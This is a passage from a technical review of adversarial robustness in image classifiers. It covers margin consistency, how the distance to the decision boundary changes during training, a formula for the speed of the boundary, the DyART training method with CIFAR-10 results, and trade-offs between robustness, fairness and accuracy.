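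Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether margins rank inputs in the same order as measured ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary, using 32 robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 of the models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so at least 84% of pairs were in the same order. Agreement did not depend on how robust the model was.

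This agreement makes the margin useful for flagging inputs close to the boundary. On these 30 models, flagging 95% of the inputs within 8/255 of the boundary also means flagging between 12% and 33% of the inputs farther away, depending on the model.

The two exceptions had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and both had false-alarm rates of about 83%. Researchers had trained both models with methods designed to increase the boundary distance itself. A plausible explanation is that these methods increase distances without making slopes more uniform, but two models are too few to establish this.

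Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the order is preserved when a network's internal features stretch distances by the same factor everywhere, at least perpendicular to the boundary. For the two exceptions, they used 5,000 images with measured distances to train a small additional network that takes these features as input and predicts the distance. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 and cut the false-alarm rates to 51% and 33%. The features therefore contained information about the distance that the logit margin had lost.

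### The distance during training

Mickisch and colleagues found that the decision boundary moves closer to the data over most of training. They used DeepFool to track the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 images at a time on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance was very small before training, jumped after the first pass through the data, and then fell, even late in training, when accuracy was barely changing.

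They found evidence against two explanations for the drop in distance. Overfitting would normally increase the test error, but the distance fell while the test error was still decreasing. If the networks were too small to combine accuracy with large distances, adversarial training would have failed too. But when they replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the same architectures kept much larger average distances on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST the distances rose slightly.

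Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distances shrank further under both kinds of training. We would expect this if the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is correctly classified but still close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. Mickisch and colleagues say this explains only part of the decline.

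Their results come from DeepFool alone, and its error may change as the network changes. They recommend checking the trend with other attacks and with verification.

### The speed of the boundary

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* replaces averages with a formula for each input. Let φ(x, θ) be the logit margin of the correct class for a network with parameters θ, and let z be the boundary point nearest to x. If training changes the parameters at the rate θ′, the distance from x to the boundary changes at the rate

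s = ∇_θ φ(z, θ)·θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(z, θ)‖\*.

The formula has a short derivation in ℓ2. The point z moves so that φ stays at zero, so the effect of its movement must cancel the effect of the changing parameters:

∇ₓφ·z′ + ∇_θφ·θ′ = 0.

Because the shortest perturbation points opposite to ∇ₓφ, the distance grows at the rate −∇ₓφ·z′/‖∇ₓφ‖. Substituting the equation above gives s. The formula also holds at a point that is only locally nearest, if φ is differentiable there.

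For the affine score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15, the input (3, 4) is 2 from the boundary. If training raises the constant −15 at a rate of 1, the margin at z, the boundary point closest to the input, rises at the same rate, and the distance grows at a rate of 1/5. The distance for the input (0, 0), which belongs to the other class, shrinks at a rate of 1/5. If training only scales all three parameters up by the same factor, the margin at z stays at zero and the boundary does not move.

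A method can therefore enlarge the logit margin without moving the boundary. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds the penalty max(0, 1 − margin)² to the training loss, along with a penalty on changes in the prediction when the input is altered. Scaling up the logits is enough to remove the margin penalty on a correctly classified input.

The researchers who derived the formula tested the effect of a single step of adversarial training on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with a robust accuracy of 0% and the other with 42%. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second had the boundary moving toward them, even though these images came from the batch used to compute the step.

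### Training to enlarge small distances

The same group's training method, DyART, minimises a cost that falls as the distance R grows:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α for R below a cutoff r₀, and 0 beyond it.

To increase R, a training step raises the correct class's margin at the nearest boundary point z rather than at the input. Each input's contribution to the step has size exp(−αR) divided by the gradient norm at z, so inputs closer to the boundary receive more weight. This preference is mild with the published CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and a cutoff of r₀ = 16/255, since exp(−αR) falls only from 1 on the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff.

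Finding z for every rival class would be too slow, so DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth function that is never smaller than that logit. This creates a "soft" boundary that is never farther from the input than the real one, and the number of gradient computations per search step doesn't depend on the number of classes.

On the network that started with no robustness, DyART reduced the share of images with an approaching boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%, among those within 4/255 of it. The effect on robust accuracy was smaller. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack for networks of the same design:

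| Training method | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES, which balances accuracy against stable predictions | 82.9% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| TRADES with images weighted by logit margin | 84.0% | 77.7% | 50.1% | 17.0% |
| MMA, which trains on the nearest adversarial examples | 83.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
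| DyART | 85.6% | 79.2% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

DyART gained 1.5 percentage points over standard adversarial training at 8/255, and TRADES was slightly better at 16/255. MMA also aims to enlarge distances, but it was well behind at every budget. DyART and MMA produced the exceptions in the margin-consistency experiments.

### Conflicts between inputs

DyART reduces a weighted total of penalties, which can fall even if some distances to the boundary shrink. Some conflict between these distances is unavoidable when inputs of different classes lie close together. But the gaps between classes that Risse and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are wide enough for every image to be well over 8/255 from the boundary, so the conflicts within that distance must come from the network and its training rather than from overlapping classes.

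Fairness can also conflict with robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) analyses two groups whose data have different spreads. Constraining a classifier to treat the groups more equally moves the boundary towards the class with the smaller spread, which reduces the average distance to the boundary over all inputs. Stricter constraints reduce it more.

Accuracy can also conflict with distance when labels are uncertain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and always belong to class A, except in a strip of width 0.01 where 60% belong to class B. A classifier that predicts B in the strip has an error rate of 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for one that predicts A everywhere. But perturbations of up to 0.005 can move any input in the strip out of it and move nearby inputs into it, which raises the first classifier's error rate to 2% and leaves the second's at 0.6%.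 Zhang, Peng and Yang use such narrow regions to prove that, for some perturbation sizes, a method whose ordinary error falls as fast as possible with more data cannot also achieve the fastest possible fall in error under attack.
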